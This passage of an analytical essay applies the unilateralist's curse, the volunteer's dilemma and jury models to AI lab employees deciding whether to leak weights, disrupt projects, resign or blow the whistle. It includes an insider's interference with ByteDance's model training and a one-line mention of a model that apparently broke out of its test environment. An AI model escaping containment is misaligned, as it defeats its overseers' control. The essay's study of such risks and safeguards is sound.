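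The government gave up its case after other newspapers published the secret, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, dismissed the case on October 1, and the magazine published its article. The courts had delayed the article for more than six months, but the ruling could not stop people it didn't cover from publishing the secret.

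These events show that others could do what the magazine had planned, but not that anyone would have done it in 1979 without the magazine, because the lawsuit had publicized that there was a secret worth finding. Similarly, later imitators may not prove that an employee's disclosure was inevitable.

The case also shows that it is easy to leave people out of the count. Bostrom and colleagues write that only four governments were thought to have the secret, and that each had chosen to keep it, though Warren counted five countries with the bomb. Counting only officials in those governments would have missed Morland, who held no secret documents. Similarly, outside researchers who test a lab's public models might discover a danger that its staff believe only insiders know about.

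### Disruption at ByteDance

Disruption is a form of spoiling, so the most pessimistic employee decides whether it happens. But disruption usually only delays one project, and whether anyone builds the technology depends on many other people.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with the training of AI models. Posts on Chinese social media put the damage at up to $10 million. ByteDance called such rumours "seriously exaggerated" and said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models (Rogelberg 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*).

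The company then sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. It alleged that the intern had disrupted a research project because they were unhappy with how the team allocated its resources, according to TechNode (2024). Insurance Journal (2024) noted that it is unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, especially for so much.

A court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but rejected its 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). The article also gives two conflicting accounts of the interference. The intern admits to interfering about five times in ten days, but says the aim was to stop another intern from mistreating colleagues, and calls this simple justice. People whose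 work was affected say the interference disrupted two projects for four months, took up a great deal of their time, and caused them a lot of stress.

None of these reports mentions a safety motive, so the case isn't evidence of how often worried employees would disrupt a lab. By the intern's account, it resembles the curse on a small scale, because one person acted alone after team members had complained to a manager without result. But the colleagues dispute that account, and a private grievance would explain the case just as well.

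The case is better evidence about whether disruption lasts. The larger of the two projects, a video-generation model called Goku, still led to a research paper. Even if the colleagues are right about the four months, the interference delayed the work without ending it. The company had reason to play down the damage in public and to claim more in court, so its statements give only a rough idea of how much damage there was. A more senior employee might do more lasting harm than an intern.

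Competition further limits the effect of disruption. Suppose one lab would finish a powerful model in 12 months and its nearest rival in 15. If an employee delays the first lab by six months, the rival finishes first, and a powerful model arrives only three months later than it otherwise would. Those three months could matter if governments were about to agree on new rules. But if the first lab was the more careful of the two, the employee has helped the less careful one finish first.

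To stop the technology altogether, people would have to disrupt every lab that could build it. Suppose the technology's true value is +1, and five people at each of three labs could each stop their own lab's work alone. The chance that someone wrongly stops any given lab is 58%, but the chance that all three labs stop is only 19% if everyone's errors are independent. The curse would still cause plenty of damage at individual labs, but it would seldom determine whether the technology exists.

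### Resignations and signatures

Some acts, such as resigning, have an effect mainly when many people take them. The physicist Joseph Rotblat set off the British atomic bomb project by confiding in colleagues, but when he later resigned from the larger American effort, the Manhattan Project, it finished the bomb without him. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he had concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

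A lab can usually hire a replacement, so a resignation has most of its effect through how other people respond. Jacob Coxon's resignation won public support from dozens of people in the industry, but Anthropic continued its work. If an employee resigns and also releases confidential documents, only the release needs checking against the curse.

Resignations can be decisive if a project depends on a few people whom the lab can't replace. Suppose a project worth +1 relies on ten specialists, each of whom leaves if they judge it harmful. If one departure is enough to end the project, the chance that it is wrongly ended is 82%. If it takes three departures, the chance is 20%, and if it takes five, the chance is 1.3%.

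Signatures add up in a similar way. If 1,000 employees each sign a statement when they think it would do good, and their errors are independent, about 159 would sign a statement whose true value is −1, and about 841 would sign one whose true value is +1. Each person adds only one name, however large their error, so one person's misjudgement hardly changes the total. An error that everyone shares could still change it a great deal.

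The curse applies best to an act that works without help, that nobody can undo, and that nobody else would have brought about.

| Act | Does it work without anyone's help? | Can it be undone? | Would someone else have done it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking model weights | Almost entirely | No | Only if comparable weights will soon be public |
| Publishing a lab's training techniques | Yes, because rivals can use them at once | No | Often, once others rediscover them |
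| Giving documents to the press | No, because an editor has to publish them | Not after publication | Possibly, if outsiders can find the same facts |
| Giving documents to a regulator | No, because officials have to act | Largely, because officials can drop the matter | Possibly, if an inspection would find the same facts |
| Disrupting a project | Yes for a delay, no for stopping the technology | Usually, at a cost in time and money | Seldom, but rivals may build the technology regardless |
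| Resigning | Rarely, unless the lab can't replace the person | Largely, because the lab can hire someone else | Others may resign too, and each departure adds to the effect |
| Signing a statement | No, because one name changes little | Partly, because a person can withdraw their name | Others may sign too, and each name adds to the effect |

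## Weighing what holds employees back

Resigning costs an employee a salary, and leaking model weights could lead to prison. The model behind the unilateralist's curse leaves out such personal consequences because it assumes that people act whenever they think doing so would be good for the world. When people stand to lose something by acting, a larger group can make it more likely that nobody acts, which is the opposite of the curse.

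### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this effect in 1985 with a game called the volunteer's dilemma. N people each decide whether to act, without knowing what the others will do. If at least one person acts, everyone gains b, and each person who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. Each person wants somebody to act but would prefer that somebody else do it.

Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, give the solution for people with equal costs. In equilibrium, where nobody could do better by behaving differently, each person acts with the same probability and is indifferent between acting and waiting. Acting brings b − c for certain. Waiting brings b if at least one of the other N − 1 people acts. If q is the chance that one person refrains, then

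b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1))

which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N people refrain is q^N, so

chance that nobody acts = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

The table shows the results when the cost is 30% of the benefit.

| People able to act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 9% |
| 5 | 26% | 22% |
| 73 | 1.7% | 29.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 30% |

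For a well-meaning lab employee, b is how much they care about the public's benefit. Suppose all 73 people who have read the alarming test results agree that releasing them would do good, and anyone who released them would suffer a personal loss worth 30% of that good. There is almost a one in three chance that nobody releases them, so their silence would not show that the release is a bad idea.

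In a large group, the chance that nobody acts approaches c/b and never exceeds it, so it stays below 1% if employees care 100 times as much about the outcome as about their own losses. In the game, everyone chooses at once, but employees can wait a month, see that nothing has happened and reconsider. Waiting for someone else may therefore delay a disclosure more often than it prevents one, which could partly explain why the rate Grimes estimated is so low.

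### Adding a cost to the curse

In the volunteer's dilemma everyone knows that the step is good. In the curse nobody knows, and acting is free. A simple way to combine them is to measure the personal cost, k, in the same units as the step's value and assume that people act only if their estimate is above k. The chance that at least one of them acts is then

P = 1 − F(k − V*)^N

A cost of 1 thus has the same effect as making every step worth 1 less.

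| Personal cost | Five people take a step worth +1 | Five people take a step worth −1 | 100 people take a step worth +1 | 100 people take a step worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | 58% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 97% | 11% | nearly 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.7% | nearly 100% | 13% |
| 3 | 11% | 0.02% | 90% | 0.3% |

A moderate cost is useful. If the two kinds of step are equally common, five people gain the public 0.21 per step when acting is free and 0.43 when it costs 1. At a cost of 3 their gain drops to 0.05, because they hardly ever act. A group of 100 gains 0.45 at that same cost, since it usually contains someone willing to pay for a good step and almost never someone who would pay for a bad one. Penalties that suit a secret known to 100 people can therefore silence the five who know a closely guarded one. (These figures leave out what the person who acts loses,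 and any temptation to wait for someone else.)

The unilateralist's curse is the stronger effect when people disagree widely about whether a step is good, and so many of them can act that someone's estimate of its benefit outweighs what they would lose by acting. If people agree that the step is good but would suffer heavily for taking it, the volunteer's dilemma is stronger. Being in a group can make the same person more or less willing to act, depending on the step. Lewis and colleagues' participants were reluctant to bear sole responsibility for a step that might do harm, so they were more willing to act when they were in a group. But when a step is plainly good and would hurt whoever takes it, people in a group have an excuse to leave it to someone else.

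### Whether people wait for one another

Experiments support only part of Diekmann's theory. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that each person volunteered less often in a larger group, as the theory predicts, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all, which contradicts it. They explain this by random variation in people's choices. Each extra person adds a chance that someone acts on impulse, much as each extra person in the unilateralist's curse adds a chance of a large error. Other experiments usually show the same pattern, according to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025).

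Przepiorka and Diekmann's own experiment, with 252 students in Zurich, fits it too. One player could steal from the others, and any victim could pay to recover everyone's money. Victims paid 47% of the time when there were two of them and 24% when there were five, but the chance that at least one paid was about the same in both cases. When one victim could recover the money at a lower cost than the rest, that victim usually paid and the others did not.

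What people stand to lose by acting varies far more at labs than it did in Zurich. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the Cognitive Revolution podcast, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release and took his worries about the safety measures to the company's board. OpenAI dismissed him from the testing programme. Labenz says on the podcast that he had it relatively easy, since he had no equity and his income didn't depend on the work. If the person who acts is often the one with the least to lose, they may not be the one who most overrates the value of acting, so there is less reason to distrust their judgement.

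*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment closer to whistleblowing, with a less reassuring result. A few insiders knew how much money a player had to share out and could reveal it to the outsiders. Close to 60% of insiders did so when nobody else could. When a second insider could also speak, and altruism was the only reason to, the share fell to 20%. If two such insiders decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 36%, so adding a potential whistleblower made disclosure less likely. There was no such fall when speaking up was in the insiders' own interest.

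Most disclosures at a lab would resemble the altruistic case, but the experiment involved small sums and put no one's career at risk. It also compared one insider with two, which tells us little about groups of 73 or 1,000. A review of research on whistleblowing, *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, likewise links the presence of other witnesses to a weaker intention to report. People don't always do what they intend, but an employee shouldn't assume that a colleague who read the same file has already reported it.

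### What speaking up costs

Dismissal is the most immediate risk. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, an allegation the researchers dispute. Whoever is right, their colleagues have reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders. Many lab staff are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and anyone who suspects retaliation will struggle to prove it.

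Leaving has also been expensive. OpenAI used to require departing employees to promise never to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. He risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a set of case studies from the AI Whistleblower Initiative. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and The Information reports that it has since removed the policy. Employees are still bound by ordinary confidentiality agreements and still risk losing unvested shares.

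Employees who win in court can still lose their careers. Lukasz Krupski raised safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but AIWI says he is still unemployed. Companies can also sue, as ByteDance did after its intern's interference. Meta used an arbitration clause to bar a former policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her book about the company. Transformer reports that at a public event in London, she let her fellow speaker answer any question that came close to the subject of Facebook.

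Anonymity reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. AIWI recounts that in February 2026, OpenAI's security team was using a special version of ChatGPT to identify who had access to leaked information by comparing news stories with internal messages and documents.

Employees who take the most serious actions also risk prosecution. The US Economic Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for stealing trade secrets, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to deliberately damage computer systems. Good intentions are not a general defence to either charge.

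Fear of these consequences seems common. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by a private firm, Movchan Agency, in which 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting because raising it felt risky. When asked why, 42% mentioned blacklisting and 40% mentioned losing equity. The 82% figure overstates silence about safety, because the question also covered concerns about accuracy and capability. Many respondents may also work outside frontier labs.

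But many people talk anyway. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources spoke to a reporter about the dangers of unreleased models. AIWI also counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists. Neither figure shows how many others stayed silent, and describing a worry to a reporter is much less drastic than handing over a file.

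### What the law protects

The law makes some disclosures less risky for employees, depending on what they reveal and to whom. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects lab employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks, but not a colleague in marketing who sees the same evidence. Protected employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the lab has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a catastrophic danger, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

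Older state laws fill part of the gap. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* explains that California protects employees who report illegal acts, and that New York also protects those who report specific dangers to public health or safety. An alarming test result may be neither illegal nor catastrophic, so an employee in California could be right to worry about it and still lack protection.

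The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and from August 2026 it also covers breaches of the AI Act. It protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to respond or the danger is imminent. The directive would give little protection to a researcher working in San Francisco.

As of August 2026, the United States had no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that would protect private-sector staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. In June, two senators proposed nearly the same protections, including for contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI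 employee who had warned the government that a model might break out of its test environment, as one later did. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected that employee.

Federal law does cover some narrower cases. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the agency has lately made less effort to enforce this rule. The SEC can also award whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, but it paid out only $60 million in the 2025 financial year, far less than before. Another federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

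Unlike general protection, awards encourage well-founded reports more than mistaken ones, because the SEC pays only if its case succeeds. Dismissal punishes both equally. An award also gives the employee a selfish reason to speak, and in Choo and colleagues' experiment people with such a reason did not leave it to someone else to act.

| Act | California's SB 53 | EU law | US federal law, August 2026 |
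|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a danger to the authorities | Protected for some staff, if the danger is catastrophic or the lab has broken the law's rules | Protected if it concerns a breach of EU law | Protected for particular wrongs, such as securities fraud |
| Giving documents to the press | Not protected | Protected only in limited circumstances | Generally not protected |
| Leaking model weights | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
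| Disrupting a project | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

Nobody needs to publish a model's weights to report that the model is dangerous, and disrupting a project isn't a report at all.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and updated it in 2026, after Anthropic had taken similar steps. Four companies told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that their policies protect people who report in good faith without being certain, according to its *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). An employee who reports a concern internally and turns out to be wrong should then have little to fear. But OpenAI's original policy sent reports through the legal team, which would also defend the company, and Transformer considers that a major conflict of interest.

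### What insiders told AIWI

Protection changes behaviour only if people know about it and trust it. In 2025 AIWI surveyed staff at frontier AI companies, and its founder, Karl Koch, described early results on Cognitive Revolution. About half of the respondents had little confidence that they could judge whether a concern was serious. None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it. Among respondents at companies that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, 55% did not know it existed. Over 90% of respondents could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

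These figures are rough. Koch did not say how many people had responded, and the survey was still running. AIWI sent links to each company's staff through its own contacts and later added a public call, so people already interested in whistleblowing were probably more likely to answer. Anonymity encourages candour but makes it harder to confirm who is answering. AIWI also campaigns for better protection and has an interest in showing that staff need it. A newer survey, designed with Coventry University and open to staff at six labs, includes trivial questions that only insiders could answer, meant to filter out impostors. AIWI plans to publish a report on it.

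Self-doubt matters to the curse because employees who know their judgement is shaky may demand a better case before acting, as they might if acting put them at personal risk. But if only the doubters drop out, the decision is left to the confident half, whose estimates may be no more accurate. The risk of a harmful step would then fall by half at most, and could even rise if confident people make larger errors.

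Distrust of officials matters more, because a report to a regulator is the disclosure with the best safeguards against error, and these respondents had no faith in it. Koch mentions some who thought their only option was to go straight to a journalist. They may be unusual, since AIWI's *AI Companies* cites SEC figures showing that three-quarters of SEC award recipients had first raised the problem at work. Still, a lab that wants to avoid leaks has a strong reason to make its internal channel trustworthy.

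### Whether staff already conform too much

Hornbein argues in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* that asking people to be more cautious could do harm if fear, loyalty and doubt already keep most of them quiet. People tend to agree with those around them, stay loyal to their group and punish dissenters, whether by imprisoning them or passing them over for promotion. A general principle of conformity would add to this pressure. Hornbein thinks anyone who opposes an act should point to the specific harm it would do.

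In a passage Hornbein quotes, Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle of conformity throughout history would have done good overall. They accept that the curse may have benefited humanity by offsetting other forces that discouraged people from acting alone. The blogger zachfreitasgroff, in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people may already conform the right amount by instinct, in which case a deliberate rule would make them conform too much. He adds that the right amount is hard to know.

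Hornbein's historical examples are less persuasive than the general argument. They include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. Both defied people who did not share their values, so the curse did not apply to them. We also remember them because they were right, so a fair test would have to include well-meaning people who acted alone with bad results.

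Armstrong had already offered a way to tell the cases apart in his 2016 response to Bostrom and colleagues. He argues that institutions usually keep the curse under control. In his example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. He thinks the curse is a serious problem where such safeguards are missing, as he expects them to be for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He counted future AI, though not the AI of 2016, as all three.

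By both Hornbein's and Armstrong's reasoning, an employee considering a report to a regulator has more reason to worry about staying silent than about the curse. The pressures Hornbein lists are strong at labs, especially when only a handful of people know a secret. An employee who sends officials a worrying test result is in much the same position as the drug researcher, since others will check the result before anyone acts on it. If AIWI's respondents are right that officials wouldn't understand the report, it may achieve little, but it is also unlikely to do much harm.

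Publishing documents is harder to judge. Hornbein's argument is strongest when people have a lot to lose by speaking and few are able to do it. It weakens when hundreds of people can pass a file to a journalist anonymously, because a leak then requires only a few of them to think the risk worthwhile. Editors do some of the checking that Armstrong wants, but they can't take back a training technique once rivals have read about it. Hornbein's demand for a specific harm helps here, because a file that exposes a safety failure may carry little risk if it contains nothing a rival could use.

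Conformity also makes it harder for a group to notice its mistakes. A commenter on Hornbein's essay points out that a group needs members who seriously consider that it might be wrong, and proposes the rule "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." If a lab discourages both leaks and dissent in meetings, its staff will share more of the same mistakes and be less able to correct one another.

Armstrong has the better argument about model weights, because the technology is new, the worst outcomes are rare and extreme, and no later stage can stop the harm once copies are circulating. The concession by Bostrom and colleagues doesn't help a would-be leaker, because it concerns lone initiatives across all of history, most of which other people could resist or reverse. Hornbein accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution, but says its dangers are so widely understood that altruists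 acting alone are at most a minor factor. That may be true of weights whose danger is obvious, but it is less convincing when some well-meaning people believe everyone should have access to powerful models.

Legal penalties discourage leaks. If errors in judgment are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a personal penalty of 1 lowers the chance that one of 1,000 people takes a step worth −3 from 74% to 3%. But if extreme errors are as common as in the Cauchy distribution, penalties barely help. For a step whose harm is 100 times the median error, a personal penalty of three median errors lowers the chance only from 95.9% to 95.5%. Losing a job or even going to prison is unlikely to deter someone who wrongly believes that a leak would save the world, so restricting access to the weights is a more dependable safeguard.

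## Deciding how far to discount one's own judgement

Only the lab can restrict access, but an employee who already has it can correct their first estimate of an action's value before acting, as a careful bidder does in an auction. The curse affects people who skip this correction.

### What a step is worth if everyone else declines

Suppose any one of five people can release a file, and one of them estimates the value of releasing it at +0.8. As in the example of the ten colleagues, assume that good and bad steps are equally common and that their true values vary about as much as people's errors in estimating them. The best first guess at the true value is then half the estimate, or +0.4.

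If any of the other four releases the file, it becomes public whatever this person does. The choice matters only if all four hold back, so the person should ask what the release is worth in that case. Suppose each of the others would release the file on an estimate above 1.13. If none of them does, all four estimates must be no higher than that, which lowers the best guess of the release's value to −0.1, so the person should hold back too. A first estimate of +2 would fall to about +0.25, which still favours release.

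Someone whose first estimate is exactly 1.13 revises it to zero, so 1.13 is the right threshold for all five. If the others use it, no one can do better by choosing a different one. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves more generally that when identical people cannot communicate, the best strategy they can all share is one that none of them can improve on alone.

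Bostrom and colleagues give the best threshold as 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. For larger groups, one can approximate the threshold as the expected highest of N errors. The highest of N estimates exceeds the true value by that amount on average, so a highest estimate of that size suggests a true value of about zero. The table compares this shortcut with the exact thresholds.

| People able to act | Best threshold | Expected highest error |
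|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.23 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.84 | 3.85 |

The shortcut is approximate and assumes that errors are normal and independent, that everyone wants the same outcome and uses the same threshold, and that good and bad steps are equally common. The threshold should be higher if most of the steps people consider are harmful, or if extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution. If errors follow a Laplace distribution, for example, it rises to about 4.6 for 1,000 people. Correlated errors lower the threshold, to about 2.3 for 1,000 people if half the variance is shared. It should also be lower for an employee who has relevant evidence that colleagues lack.

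(The Bostrom and colleagues working paper of 2013 also prints a formula for the correction, which leaves something out. It uses the chance that a person's estimate is the highest, averaged over every estimate they might have had, and that chance is one in N whatever the step is worth. The person's actual estimate has to enter the calculation. This does not affect the thresholds.)

To use the table, an employee divides the estimated benefit by the size of a typical error. Suppose an employee thinks a disclosure would do $100 million worth of good, and errors in such estimates have a standard deviation of $50 million. The estimate is then 2 standard deviations above zero. That meets the threshold if five people could make the disclosure, but not if 73 could, because the threshold for 73 is about 2.4. A rough headcount is good enough because the threshold rises slowly, from 2.3 for 60 people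 to 3.0 for 400.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually make a correction like this, because the value of a real decision is rarely a simple number. An employee who can't put a figure on the benefit can still ask whether it is two or three times as large as a plausible mistake. Someone who wants to disrupt a project should act only if the project looks harmful by the same margin.

The threshold does not necessarily prevent a group from acting. If all 73 people who have read the alarming test results use a threshold of 2.4, the chance that someone releases them is 99.8% if their release is worth +1 and about 2% if it is worth −1. An employee whose estimate is below the threshold can therefore expect someone else to release the results if doing so is good, provided that colleagues follow the same rule and fear does not stop them.

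### How colleagues decide

That last condition matters because the right threshold depends on what would have made the others act. The next table gives the best threshold for one person among five.

| How the other four decide | Best threshold for the fifth person |
|---|---|
| They act on any estimate above zero | 3.3 |
| They act on an estimate above 1.13 | 1.13 |
| They act only on an estimate above 3, because of the personal cost | 0.1 |
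| They never act | 0 |

In the first row, the other four people's inaction shows that each of them judged the step harmful, so the fifth needs an extremely high estimate to outweigh their judgements. With 72 such colleagues, the threshold would be above 50, higher than any reasonable estimate. The colleague who told the employee to leave the file alone was in effect assuming that everyone who held back had judged the step harmful.

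The third row is closer to a lab where people fear for their jobs and shares. If colleagues would not act without an overwhelming reason, their holding back is almost no evidence against disclosure, so the employee needs almost no discount. The employee still has to judge separately whether the disclosure is worth what they could lose personally. An employee who is already cautious out of fear, and who also applies the full discount for a group of bold colleagues, will correct for the same problem twice.

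### When everyone has the same kind of hint

A second version of the argument comes from the study of juries. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who must agree unanimously to convict, so any one of them can block a conviction. A juror's vote therefore matters only when all the others have voted to convict. A juror who realises this may infer that the defendant is probably guilty, and vote to convict despite private doubts. The paper shows that unanimity can therefore lead to a high probability of both wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

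*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies their result to the curse. In its example, a step is equally likely to be good or bad, and taking a bad step is as bad as failing to take a good one. Each person receives a private signal, good or bad, that is right 75% of the time.

Suppose 15 people each simply follow their own signal. If one of them has a good signal and the other 14 all hold back, that person can infer that the others had bad signals. The chance that the step is good is then less than one in 1.5 million, so following the good signal is irrational. But if everyone draws that conclusion and holds back whatever their signal, holding back is no longer evidence of a bad signal. A person with a good signal can then be 75% sure again that the step is good, and ought to act.

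People can avoid this problem by acting on a good signal only some of the time. With 15 people, the right rate is about 15%. A given colleague then holds back 89% of the time if the step is good and 96% of the time if it is bad, so one colleague's restraint is only slight evidence against the step. If all 14 colleagues hold back, that is three-to-one evidence against it, which exactly cancels the three-to-one evidence in favour from a good signal. A person with a good signal is then indifferent between acting and holding back, and the group is in equilibrium.

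| How 15 people decide | A harmful step goes ahead | A good step doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own signal | 98.7% | almost never |
| Each acts on 15% of good signals | 43% | 18% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 25% | 25% |
| A majority vote decides | 1.7% | 1.7% |

As the group grows, each person acts more rarely, but the group still makes mistakes. Harmful steps go ahead 42% of the time, and the group misses good ones 19% of the time. If people want to be 70% sure before acting, because harm would be worse than a missed opportunity, harmful steps go ahead only 12% of the time, but the group misses good ones 69% of the time.

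Rational restraint is far better than naive action, but 15 rational people still make more mistakes on average than one person deciding for all of them. Armstrong had already written that a group could plausibly do better by giving its members different roles. A vote does far better still because it uses all 15 signals.

Large groups do much better in the normal-curve model, where 1,000 people who use a threshold of 3.23 nearly always take a step worth +1 and take one worth −1 only about 1% of the time. They do better because a few people have estimates so high that they would be very unlikely unless the step were good, whereas nobody in the jury model ever has evidence stronger than three to one. An employee who feels uneasy about a test result is closer to the jury model, and one who has rerun the test and ruled out the innocent explanations is closer to the normal curve.

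The equilibrium is also poor guidance for one employee. Armstrong shows that when the best shared strategy is to act on a good signal only some of the time, one person can change how often they act on it without making the expected outcome worse. An employee who always acted on a good signal would do no harm on average if all the others kept to 15%. If several employees reasoned this way, the curse would return, so the equilibrium only helps a group whose members have all accepted the same rule.

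Both models assume that people can't talk to each other, though real colleagues and jurors can. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds either limited communication among jurors or the possibility of a mistrial, and identifies general conditions under which honest voting is rational again and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. If staff who had read the same file could compare their views, they would have much less need to guess what their colleagues' restraint meant.

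### Whether people reason this way

Some people second-guess their own evidence. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave groups of three or six a jury-like task under either majority rule or unanimity. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. They declined to use a veto that their own evidence supported, and an employee correcting for the unilateralist's curse would need the same kind of restraint.

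Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the reverse of what the theory predicts. They could explain both results by allowing for random error in people's votes, since a single stray vote can block a conviction under unanimity. The juries had only three or six members, too few to show how hundreds of people would behave.

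Experiments on the winner's curse are less encouraging. *Cursed Rationalizability* reviews them and reports that people still make the mistake when the stakes are high and they have moderate experience. It fades only among extremely experienced bidders. Managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts in their ordinary work, did no better than students when Dyer and colleagues tested them in 1989. The managers probably had rules of thumb that worked in their own trade but failed to apply them in an unfamiliar setting. Dyer and colleagues expected the curse to be strongest where people come and go too quickly to learn. Lab employees considering drastic action are in that situation, since hardly anyone considers it more than once.

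*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* offers some evidence on the other side, citing work by Hendricks and colleagues, who found impressively rational bidding by firms in federal auctions. But firms that bid repeatedly can learn from their losses and hire specialists to calculate how far to discount their estimates, while an employee who isn't even allowed to discuss the decision can't do either.

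*Cursed Rationalizability* illustrates the mistake with a small game. Conditions are good with probability three-quarters. One player sees the conditions and enters only if they are good. A second player can't see them, and gains 1 by entering if the first has entered. If the first has stayed out, the second loses 1 by entering in good conditions and 5 in bad ones.

The first player stays out only when conditions are bad, so entering is worth ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 5 = −0.5 to the second player, who should not enter. A second player who knows that the first stays out a quarter of the time, but thinks this is unrelated to conditions, will make a mistake. The expected loss when the first player is absent will seem to be 2 instead of 5, so entering will seem to be worth +0.25. An employee who knows that everyone else has declined to release a file, and attributes this to chance, is making the same mistake.

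People can make this mistake even when they understand how others behave. *Cursed Rationalizability* cites a 2025 experiment by Nagel and colleagues, whose participants bid against computers that copied the participants' own past behaviour. The results are evidence against the idea that bidders simply hold false beliefs about their rivals. Other recent experiments suggest that much of the winner's curse comes from trouble with contingent thinking, which means working out what would be true if a particular event occurred. Telling an employee that 72 others have read the file may therefore do little good. It would probably help more to ask, "If all of them decided against this, what might they have noticed?"

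### Voting, imagining a vote and deferring

Few people can be trusted to do the calculation, so Bostrom and colleagues also offer rules that change what people do without changing what they believe. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought." The simplest rule gives the decision to the tallest person able to act. The example is deliberately silly, but the rule works because height is unrelated to optimism.

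The next table compares the options for five people with normal, independent errors.

| Rule | A step worth +1 goes ahead | A step worth −1 goes ahead | What people must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | over 99.9% | 58% | Nothing |
| The tallest decides | 84% | 16% | Who is tallest |
| Each uses a threshold of 1.13 | 95% | 8% | A common rule |
| A majority vote decides | 97% | 3% | Their votes |
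| All average their estimates | 99% | 1% | Their estimates |

Secrecy makes the best rules the hardest to use. Bostrom and colleagues would have people promote a majority vote among everyone able to act, then accept the result. An employee who called a vote on leaking a file would reveal the plan to dozens of colleagues, any of whom could report it. The vote would also have to bind the person who called it. In a geoengineering example, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a country determined to go ahead whatever the result should perhaps have no vote, since it gives up nothing in return for its influence on the others.

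Open collective decisions work better where the subject is not secret. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines. They could debate the danger without revealing anything a rival could exploit. AI lab staff can also openly discuss a general question, such as when a company ought to tell a regulator about an alarming test, and agree on an answer before anyone is tempted to act on a particular file.

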